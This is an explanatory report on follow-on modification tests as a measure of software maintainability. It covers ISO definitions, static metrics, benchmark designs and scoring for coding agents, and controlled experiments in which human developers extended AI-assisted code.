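# Follow-on modification tasks as a test of code maintainability

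## Maintainability, and testing it by asking for a later change

Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently someone can modify software to correct, improve or adapt it. In a follow-on modification test, someone receives existing code and a request to change it, and the tester records how often such changes succeed, what they break and what resources they use. Researchers ran these tests with hired programmers well before AI coding tools arrived. They now also run them with coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely on their own, because someone will later have to change the code that agents write.

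Suppose two programmers each write a program that prints receipts for a shop, where every item carries 20% sales tax. The first programmer puts the tax calculation in one function and calls it for each item. The second adds up the whole order, multiplies the sum by 1.2, and works out the discount, the delivery charge and any refund from that taxed sum. Both programs print the right receipt for all forty of the shop's sample orders. Then the government cuts the tax on books to 5%. The first program needs three lines changed in its tax function, but the second needs a rewrite because it applies the tax to the total instead of to each item.

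Forty more sample orders would not have exposed the difference, because tests compare only output, and under the original tax rule the two programs print identical receipts for any order. Their code is arranged differently, but this has no effect until someone has to edit it. The effect also depends on the edit. If the government had raised the single rate to 21%, the second program would have needed one changed number. A follow-on test therefore gives a result only for particular changes, and its value depends largely on whether the tester picks changes like those that real software undergoes.

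*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a code-search program built around text patterns works well until a new requirement asks for searches by grammatical structure, and the whole design has to be replaced. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a program, one written by a human and one by an agent, that both passed their tests. An agent then made the same change to each, and only the version built on the human's code passed.

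### The ISO definition

The usual definition of maintainability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard on software product quality. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), replaced one from 2011. According to arc42, a reference site on software architecture, the new edition defines a product as maintainable if "the intended maintainers" can modify it "with effectiveness and efficiency". Many research papers still quote the 2011 definition, which is equivalent for the purposes of this report.

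The standard divides maintainability into five sub-qualities. The draft of a companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), gives their current meaning:

- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others
- reusability: parts of the product can serve in other systems
- analysability: maintainers can work out what a change would affect, why something fails, or which part to edit
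- modifiability: maintainers can change the product without introducing defects or making it worse
- testability: maintainers can design and run tests that show whether the product meets a requirement

"Effectiveness and efficiency" describe an act of modification. A change is effective if it works and leaves the rest of the program intact, and efficient if it takes little time and effort. Reading the program's text can't establish either with certainty, and the obvious way to find out is to have somebody make a change. The draft standard measures modifiability this way. One of its measures compares the time each modification took with the time the team expected. Another is the fraction A/B, where B is the number of modifications made and A is the number finished on time without causing a failure. A team that makes 20 changes, 15 of them on time and without causing a failure, scores 0.75.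 *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning in timing developers on a second task. More maintainable code should take less effort to evolve, so completion time is a usable proxy for maintainability.

One objection to this test is that it measures the programmer instead of the code. *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser, 2007) made this criticism of an earlier ISO standard, which measured the performance of maintenance staff. A change may be slow because the code is tangled or because the programmer is inexperienced. The paper also compared relying on past repair times to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The objection is fair when a company times its own staff on a single system. It is much weaker when comparable editors make the same change to two versions of the code, because differences in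 skill then affect the results for both versions.

### Technical debt

Programmers often describe poor maintainability as a kind of debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, writing that "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt" (quoted in slides from ENASE 2017, a software engineering conference). *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition now in general use, which dates from a 2016 seminar. Technical debt consists of design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but make future changes more costly or even impossible. The principal is what it would cost now to build a better solution. The interest is the extra cost in the meantime from slower work, new defects and lost quality.

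A shortcut creates extra work, the "interest" on technical debt, only when someone changes the code. If the receipt program never has to handle a second tax rate, its shortcut never creates that work. A follow-on test asks for one or a few changes early and measures the extra work they take. Avgeriou and colleagues also caution against using "technical debt" for everything wrong with a project. This matters for the evidence about agents, since a plain mistake left in the code can spoil later work just as a clumsy design can.

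### Static measures

Follow-on tests are slow and expensive, so most assessments of maintainability rely on static measures, which a tool computes from the code's text or structure without running or changing it.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A function drawn as a flow chart with N boxes and E arrows has a complexity of E − N + 2. For ordinary code this equals the number of yes-or-no decision points plus one, so a function with two conditions and one loop scores 4.

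Cognitive complexity is a later measure meant to track how hard code is to follow. It adds a penalty for each break in the straight-line flow, and a larger penalty when the break is nested inside another. Three conditions in a row score 3, while three nested conditions score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, although the cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

A program's Halstead volume depends on its operators (such as plus signs) and operands (such as variables and numbers). If a program has N of these symbols in total, n of them distinct, its volume is N × log₂ n. For example, a program with 50 symbols, 16 of them distinct, has a volume of 200. Heitlager and colleagues point out that for languages such as Java nobody has settled what counts as an operator, so two tools can compute different volumes for the same file.

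The Maintainability Index combines several of these measures into one figure:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(HV) − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln(LOC) + 50 sin √(2.46 COM)

HV, CC and LOC are the average Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines of code per module, and COM is the percentage of comment lines, which some versions omit. A higher index is supposed to mean more maintainable code. According to van Deursen's *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (2014), Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister derived the formula in 1992 from a handful of Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal. Engineers rated each system from 1 to 100, and a regression on 40 candidate measures picked the combination that best fitted their ratings, so the index predicts how those engineers would have rated a system.

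Microsoft's Visual Studio still uses the 1990s constants, but it omits the comment term and rescales the score to run from 0 to 100. It rates any score of 20 or more as highly maintainable, a threshold for which van Deursen could find no justification. A program without comments whose average module has a Halstead volume of 1,000, a cyclomatic complexity of 10 and 100 lines scores 58 on the original formula. That is below the lower of the two rule-of-thumb thresholds (85 and 65) that a 1994 paper proposed. Visual Studio gives the same program 34 and rates it highly maintainable. Size also affects the score much more than complexity does. Doubling the average complexity lowers the original score by 2.3 points, while doubling the lines lowers it by 11. Averaging also hides the few very complicated modules where problems tend to occur.

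Code smells are recognisable patterns that experienced developers would want to tidy up, such as duplicated passages or a "God Class" that does far too much of a program's work. One of the tools that count them is CodeHealth, made by the company CodeScene, where Borg works. It starts each file at a score of 10 and lowers the score towards 1 for each of more than 25 kinds of smell it detects.

All of these measures only predict how much effort a later change will take, and the predictions need checking against actual changes. There is some support for cognitive complexity as a measure of how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets and found that the measure rises with the time people need to comprehend a snippet and with how hard they rate it. But reading a snippet is only part of changing a system.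 In *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) compared static measures with the effort of six developers who each made changes to four systems that did the same job. The measures disagreed with one another, and only the system's size and low cohesion (classes whose parts have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with extra effort. Four systems is a small sample for a correlation, but Patel and colleagues found something similar on a larger set of small cases. In 405 cases, an agent's later change had succeeded on only one of two starting versions, and differences between the versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and Halstead volume did not help predict which one.

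### How benchmarks test coding agents

Most follow-on tests of agents reuse the setup of existing coding benchmarks, along with some of their terms. A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. A commit is one recorded change in that history. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the main version, usually so that other developers can review them first. An issue is a written bug report or request.

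A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that passes it the task, runs the commands it issues and returns the results. The agent plans, edits, runs the code and revises until it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples, and SWE-agent is a harness that researchers often use. Orlanski and colleagues chose the model makers' own harnesses for their tests because companies train their models to work in them, so a result belongs to the pair of model and harness. (Confusingly, "evaluation harness" means the separate software that runs the grading tests.)

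SWE-bench is the benchmark whose format most others copy. Each task consists of a real issue, the repository as it stood before developers dealt with that issue, the developers' own solution, and a set of tests. The agent receives the issue and the repository. It never sees the hidden tests that will grade its work, and these are of two types. New-behaviour tests, which the literature calls fail-to-pass, check that the change does what the issue asks. Regression tests, or pass-to-pass, check that existing behaviour survives. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, state the conditions formally. If S₀ is the repository before the developers' solution and S₁ the repository after it, then:

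- new-behaviour tests: T(S₀) = fail, T(S₁) = pass
- regression tests: T(S₀) = pass, T(S₁) = pass

For the receipt program, a new-behaviour test would order a book and check that the tax is 5%, and a regression test would order a lamp and check that the receipt is the same as before. The agent solves the task if its version passes both types of test. Benchmarks commonly report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With one attempt per task, this is the share of tasks solved.

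After grading, the benchmark discards the agent's code, and the next task starts again from code that human developers wrote. An agent could therefore solve every task the way the second receipt programmer did without lowering its score. Orlanski and colleagues make the same complaint about some newer benchmarks that run over several steps but start from human-built projects, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions.

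### The four parts of a follow-on test

Every follow-on test has four parts: a first author, who wrote the code being tested; the starting code, which is the repository as it stands when the later work begins; a follow-on task, which is the change the tester requests; and a follow-on editor, who makes that change. Studies differ mainly in their choices for these four parts.

| Study | First author | Starting code | Follow-on task | Follow-on editor |
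|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | a developer, with or without an AI assistant | a Java web application with one feature added | evolve the application further | a different developer, without AI |
| Orlanski and colleagues | an agent | the agent's own program so far | the next set of requirements | the same agent |
| Patel and colleagues | an agent or a human | a repository where the first author has supplied missing functions | the original benchmark issue | an agent |
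| Pan and colleagues | an agent or the project's developers | a repository after one or two earlier changes | the next change from the project's history | an agent |

The starting code needs particular care because it can hamper the editor in two ways. It may work but be hard to change, like the second receipt program. Pan and colleagues call this code debt, and they note that the remedy is better-structured code. The starting code may also already contain a mistake, so that the program fails even if the editor does the new task well. They call these inherited test failures, for which the remedy is agents that leave no earlier test failing.

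The editor can be the agent that wrote the code, another agent or a human developer. When an agent edits its own code, Orlanski and colleagues withhold the earlier conversation, so that it has to work from the code alone, as a newcomer would. The choice of editor matters because the ISO definition refers to the *intended* maintainers, and code that is easy for an agent to extend may be hard for a person, or the reverse. Patel and colleagues left out human editors because they would have had to recruit many developers. However, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which follows agent-written code after it enters a project, found that humans make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify it.

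## What a follow-on test compares and how it is scored

Suppose an agent adds the 5% tax on books to the receipt program, then fails at its next task, adding refunds. The failed test doesn't show whether the starting code has a mistake in the book tax, the starting code is hard to change, or refunds are hard to get right in any version of the program.

Each task in a chain starts from the code the previous task left, so a fall in success along the chain can reflect a mix of three causes. The code may be getting harder to change, earlier mistakes may be accumulating, or the later tasks may just be harder.

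### Running one task from two starting codes

To control for the difficulty of the task, the tester runs it once from each of two versions of the code and keeps everything else the same: the request, the editor, the hidden tests, and the limits on time and model calls. One version usually comes from the project's developers and the other from an agent. A task that is too hard from both versions fails in both runs and adds nothing to the difference between them. Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, on this paired design, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) also uses it.

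To separate mistakes from awkward structure, the tester also runs the hidden tests of all earlier tasks on the starting code before the editor begins. If any fail, the editor inherits a mistake. If they all pass, the code is verified, and a lower success rate on tasks that start from it suggests that it is harder to change. However, verified code can still contain a mistake that no test covers, and the tester would then wrongly attribute the resulting failures to structure.

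An earlier test can also fail because of the benchmark itself, for instance if the developers later deliberately changed the behaviour it checks. Pan and colleagues therefore apply the developers' own changes in order and require the tests of all earlier tasks to keep passing, except tests of behaviour that the developers later redefined. If an earlier test then fails in an agent's run, the agent's code caused the failure.

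If the first author did more than the earlier tasks asked, the starting code may already do what the new task requests, and the editor is credited with a success without having to add the behaviour. Testers can find these cases by running the tests for the new behaviour before the editor starts. In Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of human and agent code, such cases made up 12 to 20% of the tasks, depending on the model, so the paper gives results with and without them.

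### The scores

Take m follow-on tasks. For task number i, let:

- Nᵢ = 1 if the finished code passes the hidden tests for the new task, and 0 otherwise
- Eᵢ = 1 if it passes every test of earlier work that still applies, and 0 otherwise
- Rᵢ = 1 if at least one test that passed on the starting code now fails, and 0 otherwise

The basic scores are averages of these:

- resolve rate on the new task alone = ΣNᵢ / m
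- resolve rate with all earlier tests passing = ΣNᵢEᵢ / m
- regression rate = ΣRᵢ / m

Suppose the starting code already gets the delivery charge wrong, and the editor adds the book tax correctly without touching delivery. Then N = 1, E = 0 and R = 0. The editor did what the task asked and broke nothing, but the task still counts as a failure if earlier tests must also pass. When the starting code has inherited failures, a gap on that score therefore comes partly from how the score is defined. The resolve rate on the new task alone better shows whether those failures hinder the editor.

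Regression rates from different studies are rarely comparable. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) count requirements, and found that 11.4% of those that had once worked failed a later check. Cuadron and Gupta count chains, including any in which a passing test broke, even if the agent later repaired it. Longer chains are therefore more likely to be counted, even if the agent is no more likely to break something at each step.

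Whole-chain success also has a lenient and a strict form. Under the lenient rule, a chain of K tasks succeeds if the code after the last task passes all the tests that still apply. The strict rule requires every task to have succeeded at the time:

N₁E₁ × N₂E₂ × … × N_K E_K = 1

Cuadron and Gupta report both. The strict rule lowers the scores of their ten models by 10 to 15 percentage points, because agents sometimes repair an earlier mistake before the chain ends.

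For a paired test, let Yᵢ be whichever measure of success the tester has chosen, with A for the agent's code and D for the developers' code. The paired difference is:

Δ = Σ(Yᵢᴬ − Yᵢᴰ) / m

A negative value means the same tasks are solved less often from the agent's code than from the developers' code. Tasks with the same result in both runs cancel out, so the formula reduces to (a − d) / m, where a is the number of tasks solved only from the agent's code and d is the number solved only from the developers' code.

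### Measuring effort

The ISO definition also includes efficiency, which testers measure by the editor's working time, the number of lines changed or, for agents, the tokens used (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Each measure has weaknesses. For example, a long change may come from a wordy editor, and an agent's running time depends on how busy its servers are. When users supervise an agent, their effort matters too. Feng and colleagues counted the messages a simulated user had to send to report failures. The average ranged from fewer than two per task for the best models to four for the worst.

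Pan and colleagues compare effort on each task by a log ratio:

log ratio = ln[(xᴬ + 1) / (xᴰ + 1)]

Here x is the number of tokens or model requests, and adding 1 avoids dividing by zero. If an editor uses 240,000 tokens when starting from the agent's code and 200,000 when starting from the developers' code, the ratio is 1.2 and its logarithm is 0.18. Logarithms give savings and increases equal weight, so a task that takes twice the effort and another that takes half average out to zero. The plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, would average 1.25 and wrongly suggest that the agent's code takes more effort overall.

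Effort is hard to compare when a run fails, because an agent that gives up after two minutes uses few tokens even if its starting code was hard to work with. Pan and colleagues therefore compare effort only on tasks that the agent solved from both starting codes with all earlier tests passing, which leaves 325 of their 1,996 pairs.

Comparing effort only on solved tasks leaves out the cases where bad code would do the most harm. If the agent's code makes three of ten tasks so laborious that the editor runs out of budget, those three drop out as failures, and the other seven may show no extra effort. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the missing cases take more effort. At the same point in a chain, failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many tokens as passing ones, although the paper notes that difficult code may have caused both the failure and the extra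 work. Equal effort on solved tasks is therefore weak evidence that two versions are equally easy to change, and the comparison should also include success rates.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, the editor attempts each of 200 tasks twice, once starting from developer code and once from agent code. The editor solves 120 (60%) from the developer code and 100 (50%) from the agent code, so the paired difference is −10 percentage points. The tester then checks the agent's starting code and finds inherited failures in 80 of the 200 pairs.

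| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Solved from developer code | Solved from agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has inherited failures | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 (25%) | −25 points |
| passes all earlier tests | 120 | 80 (67%) | 80 (67%) | 0 |
| all pairs | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) | −10 points |

The pairs with inherited failures make up 40% of the total, so their 25-point gap accounts for all 10 points of the overall gap. Where the agent's code was verified, the editor did equally well from either version, which suggests that the gap came from the agent's mistakes rather than from how it arranged its code.

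However, the pairs are split by how the agent did earlier, and agents make more mistakes in difficult projects, so the two groups differ in difficulty. The column for developer code shows this difference. Even without the agent's mistakes, the editor solved only 50% of the tasks in the group with earlier failures, against 67% in the other group. In the runs from agent code, the rates were 25% and 67%. About 17 points of that 42-point gap come from harder tasks, so attributing the whole gap to inherited failures would overstate their effect.

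Cuadron and Gupta found the same effect in real data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% of the tasks that followed its faulty solutions, compared with 3.8% of those that followed its correct ones. When it attempted the first group of tasks starting from the developers' code instead, it still failed 13.1% of them. Harder tasks therefore accounted for roughly half of the 18-point gap, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, harder tasks explained none of the gap.

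The difference in difficulty also limits what the 120 verified pairs can prove, because they come from projects where the agent had done well so far, and awkward structure might matter more in harder projects. In the other 80 pairs, the agent's code may be badly structured as well as wrong, and splitting the pairs this way doesn't show how much each fault contributed. A tester could have the mistakes repaired and rerun the task, but the mistakes an agent manages to repair are probably the easier ones.

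### Small failure rates in long chains

If each task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of K tasks has no failures with probability pᴷ. An agent that succeeds on 97% of tasks would therefore complete about 54% of 20-task chains without a failure, while one that succeeds on 94% would complete only about 29%. Two agents with similar success rates on single tasks can thus have very different success rates on chains.

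Real agents follow this arithmetic closely. For each of ten models, Cuadron and Gupta measured how often a chain with no failures so far had its first failure on the next task, and used that rate to predict the share of 20-task chains that would finish without a failure. All ten predictions were within 3 percentage points of the true figure. For Claude Opus 5.5, which failed about 3% of the time, the formula predicts 56.8% and the true figure was 55.7%. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, which failed about 6% of the time, it predicts 28.7% and the true figure was 27.5%.

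A steady rate of ordinary mistakes produces a low whole-chain score, so a low score is not evidence that code becomes harder to change as a chain goes on. There may still be a worsening trend, because for every model the failure rate over the last five tasks was at least as high as over the first five. However, the later tasks may also have been harder.

The formula covers only the first failure in each chain, because after that the editor is working on faulty code and the tasks are no longer independent. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same task 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Much of what happens in a chain therefore depends on a few hard tasks, which is a good reason to use the paired design.

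### Which change the tester asks for

If the original author could foresee the later change, a good result may only show that the author prepared for it, and the code may be no easier to change in other ways. An unforeseeable change is a better test of general flexibility, but it is hard to blame the author for a bad result. Feng and colleagues sorted the later requirements in their benchmark by how foreseeable they were. Of 147 groups of requirements, 42 continued in a direction that earlier requests had pointed to, and for 16 of these the author already knew enough to build the feature early at little risk. Another 85 needed information that nobody had provided yet.

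Feng and colleagues found that twelve models completed 51.6% of the projects when the requirements arrived in steps, and 40.3% when the models received the same requirements all at once. Part of the reason may be that each new request gives the agent another working session and a smaller problem to concentrate on. Comparing the two conditions therefore doesn't isolate the value of knowing the requirements in advance.

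Scores also depend on the type of change. Shen and colleagues distinguish requests that extend a program, correct earlier behaviour, or contradict an earlier requirement. In the first three rounds of their chains, agents passed 43% of the extensions, 32% of the corrections and 25% of the contradictions. A benchmark made up of extensions will make the same code look easier to change than one that includes the other two types.

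A later task must also involve the first author's code to test it. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones, and the developers' solution to a typical task changes 17 lines in one file. Small, separate changes like these are a weak test of a program's design. Agent and developer code could do equally well on them and still differ on a change that affects the whole program, like the second tax rate in the receipt example.

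### Who makes the change, and what they remember

When an agent edits its own code, the author and editor share the same habits. This could help because the code is arranged the way the model expects, or hurt because the model may misread the same requirement twice. Pan and colleagues tested agents only on their own code or the developers', so their results don't show how well one agent edits another's code. To find out whether agents do better on their own code, a tester would have to give each author's code to each editor, since otherwise a poor result may only mean that the editor is weak.

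KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, used an arrangement of this kind with three open-weight models. They interrupted an agent partway through a task and had the same or a different model continue from the same files, with or without a record of what the first agent had done. The record cut the median number of steps (agent actions and tool results) by 20 to 59%. It raised the share of tasks solved by much less, 1 to 15 percentage points. These tasks were unfinished, and there is probably less to rediscover when making a follow-on change to finished code. Still, an editor that remembers writing the code, or has notes on it, will tend to make the code look easier to change than it would be for a newcomer.

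Benchmarks differ in whether the agent keeps the same conversation from one task to the next. *EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents extend web applications over ten requests, uses one conversation throughout. Pan and colleagues start every task in a fresh session, as Cuadron and Gupta do in their main test. The choice may have little effect on success rates. When Cuadron and Gupta had three models continue from faulty code, starting a fresh conversation changed the failure rate on the next task by about a percentage point or less for two models and raised it by 4 points for Claude Fable 5.

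### What happens after a failed task

When a task in a chain fails, the tester can let the agent continue, stop the chain, restore working code or report the error.

Continuing comes closest to how people use an agent that they leave unsupervised, and it is the only option that shows how far a mistake spreads. But every later result then reflects both the difficulty of the new task and the damage from the old one, so the tester needs paired runs to interpret it.

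Shen and colleagues stop the chain at the first failure. A chain of K tasks scores (r₁ + … + r_K) / K, where rᵢ is 1 if task i passes and 0 if it fails or never runs. Because of the early stop, the agent never works on code that has already failed a test, so a later failure cannot come from a known earlier one. But the score depends heavily on the order of the tasks. An agent that can do all but one of ten tasks scores 0.3 if the hard one comes fourth and 0.8 if it comes ninth. The agent also gets no credit for being able to recover from a failure.

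If the tester replaces the agent's failed code with the developers' version, earlier failures don't affect later tasks, and the results show how hard each task is. But the agent then no longer has to build on its own code, which is also a weakness of SWE-bench. The developers' version is most useful in a paired comparison, where the agent attempts the same task on its own code and on the developers' code.

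Reporting errors to the agent makes this a test of supervised work, and the amount of detail in the report matters. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes users who explain the fix, who point out the faulty behaviour, who say only whether the work passed, and who say nothing. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, reporting failures raised the completion rate from 51.6% to 64.1%, but it did not remove inherited mistakes, because only 15.4% of the failed stages were fully correct after the two permitted repair attempts. The score also depends on how well the agent repairs code when told of a fault, not only on how easy the code is to extend.

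### Chance and repeated repositories

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. With the set-up unchanged, an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time. On the EvoWeb benchmark, two models' grades were 0.001 apart, but each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the difference doesn't show which model is better.

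With repeated attempts, a tester can also report how dependable an agent is. Suppose it solves a task in c of n attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from these succeeds (pass@k), and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k), are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts has a pass@2 of 87% and a pass^2 of 33%. Readers need to know which figure a benchmark uses, because a best-of-several score such as pass@2 makes any starting code look easier to work with.

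Pairing does not remove this randomness. A task may succeed from developer code and fail from agent code by luck, so a single pair proves little. Pan and colleagues estimate the effect of chance from the first task of each chain, where both runs start from identical code. The success rates there should be equal but differed by 1.8 points, so a gap of that size on later tasks would be very little evidence that one starting codebase is easier to modify.

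How sure we can be of a paired difference depends on how many tasks had different results for the two versions. In the worked example, the 10-point gap could come from the editor solving 35 tasks only with the developer code and 15 only with the agent code. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 50 tasks would be as likely to favor one version as the other, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. The same gap could also come from 100 tasks against 80, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

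All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. They are not if many come from the same repository, because one awkward program can spoil every task built on it. If 200 tasks come from 50 repositories, four from each, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.3, then by a standard approximation they provide about as much information as 105 independent tasks. Pan and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole repositories, as do Cuadron and Gupta. Both teams draw repositories at random thousands of times, recalculate the result each time, and report the range that covers the middle 95% of results. For Cuadron and Gupta's whole-chain scores, this made the ranges 1 to 3 points wider than treating every chain as independent.

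## Experiments in which human developers make the later change

A tester can run the same agent on two versions of a program, because each run can start with no memory of the last. But a human developer who has added the book tax to one version of the receipt program will remember how, and will add it faster to the other, whichever version is better arranged. Most experiments with people therefore give each version to different developers. Some programmers work several times faster than others, so chance differences between the groups can easily hide a real difference between the versions.

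### Experiments before AI assistants

About twenty years ago, the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway ran a series of maintainability experiments, some of them with hired professionals. *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style* (Arisholm and Sjøberg, 2004) compared two Java designs that did the same job. In the centralised design, one class held most of the logic and the other classes mainly supported it. The delegated design divided the logic and data among many classes, each with its own responsibility. In a centralised receipt program, for example, one large class would calculate every tax, discount and delivery charge, while in a delegated one each item would calculate its own tax. Experts at the time considered delegation the best object-oriented style and centralised control bad design.

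After an earlier experiment with 48 students, the researchers had 99 professional consultants and 59 students make the same changes to one of two designs, using ordinary professional tools. The senior consultants finished sooner with the delegated design, as the experts would have predicted, but undergraduates and junior consultants struggled to understand it and did far better with the centralised one.

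So the better design depended on who had to change it. This kind of effect can disappear in an average. If half the developers in an experiment are 30 minutes faster with one version and the other half are 30 minutes slower, the average difference is zero, even though the choice of version affects every developer's time.

Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, used the same setup as the 2012 comparison of static measures, with six developers and four equivalent systems, but analysed individual files. A plug-in recorded how long the developers spent on each file, and the researchers compared these times with the code smells in the 298 modified files. After adjusting for file size and number of changes, they found that none of the 12 smells was significantly associated with extra effort. These two factors accounted for almost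 all of the variation that the model explained.

The adjustment for size matters because long files contain more smells and also take longer to work on, so a simple count of smells would seem to predict effort even if smells did no harm. However, smells were not assigned to files at random, and the sample was again small. The experiment is good evidence that size affects effort but weaker evidence that smells don't, particularly for problems that involve several files.

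### Handing AI-assisted code to another developer

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2024) modelled their study, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, on the Simula experiments. It is a registered report, meaning that they published their hypotheses, measures and planned tests before collecting any data, so they could not later choose whichever measure gave the most striking result. They expected AI assistance to make the resulting code easier to change.

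The experiment ran in two phases from October 2024 to January 2025. Borg and colleagues recruited volunteers online, largely through a co-author's YouTube channel. Of the 449 who signed up, 151 submitted a working solution, and 95% of those were professional developers.

All the developers worked on RecipeFinder, a web application of about 2,000 lines that the researchers had deliberately written to a mediocre standard. In Phase 1, developers added a filter for the total time a recipe takes and fixed a planted bug. This produced 39 solutions written with an AI assistant and 37 without one. In Phase 2, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a second filter, for the cost per serving. They did not know who had written the solution, and they were not allowed to use AI. Forty completed the task starting from AI-assisted code, and 35 starting from code written without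 AI.

Only solutions that passed three acceptance tests went on to Phase 2. The starting code was therefore close to verified, so any difference between the groups should mostly reflect how easy the code was to change.

| Result of Phase 2 | Starting code written with AI | Starting code written without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
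| Mean CodeHealth, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

Test coverage is the share of the program's lines that its tests run. None of the four differences is statistically significant. Completion times overlap heavily between the two groups, even though the medians look far apart. A randomly chosen developer with AI-assisted code would be faster than a randomly chosen developer from the other group in only about 54% of cases.

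The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the effect. They focused on starting code from habitual AI users, where they expected the largest effect. Their best estimate was that such code reduced the next developer's time by 12.6%. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a 46% reduction and a 33% increase. The probability of any reduction was 76%, but it fell below 40% when the researchers started from a pessimistic assumption, so the data were too weak to show whether such code saves the next developer time.

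### What the null result excludes

A result of "no significant difference" rules out only effects that the experiment would probably have detected. With 75 developers in Phase 2, Borg and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. They had planned for 128 developers, which would have given them the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. With 75, the chance of detecting a difference of that size was 57%, and for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations it was 17%.

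If completion times had a standard deviation of 150 minutes, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 100 minutes, on a task that typically took under three hours. It would usually miss a difference of 30 minutes. By the standard formula, detecting that difference reliably would require about 390 developers in each group.

The confidence interval in the table is consistent with anything from AI-assisted code saving the next developer an hour and a half to it adding 38 minutes, about a fifth of the typical time. A delay that long would matter in practice. In Phase 1, developers who used AI had a median completion time 30.7% shorter than those who did not. If adding a feature by hand takes three hours, AI would save 55 minutes, and two later changes that each took 38 minutes longer would more than cancel that saving. The experiment makes a very large penalty unlikely, but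 it doesn't show that AI saves time in writing the code without slowing later changes.

Much of the variation in times was unrelated to the starting code. Many participants had not used Java for years or had trouble installing the tools. One spent five minutes on the code changes and an hour and a half on the whole task, while another worked for 13 hours to make the result good enough for a real client. Random assignment prevents such differences from favouring one group on average, but it doesn't remove the noise. Setup time also dilutes the measured effect of the code, because installing Java takes just as long whichever version a participant edits.

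The completion times were also unreliable. Almost half the participants took breaks, and the researchers had to ask them afterwards how long they had actually worked, to the nearest half hour. The researchers discarded 11 completion times of more than 16 hours, including three from Phase 2. In the model, developers who took breaks needed 2.7 times as long as those who worked straight through, a much larger effect than any the researchers could attribute to AI.

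Another problem is that the comparison includes only developers who finished. The researchers assigned 225 people to Phase 2, and two-thirds of them never submitted a valid solution. Many probably never started, but if people gave up more often on one kind of code, the completion times would not show it. Comparing an agent's effort only on the tasks it solved has the same problem.

Finally, the second task was easy. It asked participants to add a cost filter to a search for which the first developer had already built a time filter, and some said they needed only a few lines of code. Because a cost filter is such a natural extension of a time filter, the task was a weak test of how the code was arranged.

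### Who wrote the starting code

Phase 2 randomised which code each new developer received, but the developers who first wrote that code had not been randomly assigned to use AI. Borg and colleagues assigned AI to those who said they preferred working with it, partly because people who like AI tools might have used them even when told not to. The AI group contained more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java programmers than the other group.

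The two kinds of starting code therefore differ in their authors as well as in the use of AI. If the assistants improved the code while the authors' inexperience made it worse, the two effects could have cancelled out. The Bayesian analysis adjusts for the first authors' self-rated Java skill, but a three-point scale can't capture every difference between people who like AI tools and people who don't. The 30.7% time saving in Phase 1 is also observational, because the groups were self-selected, though it fits with earlier randomised experiments that also found AI users to be faster.

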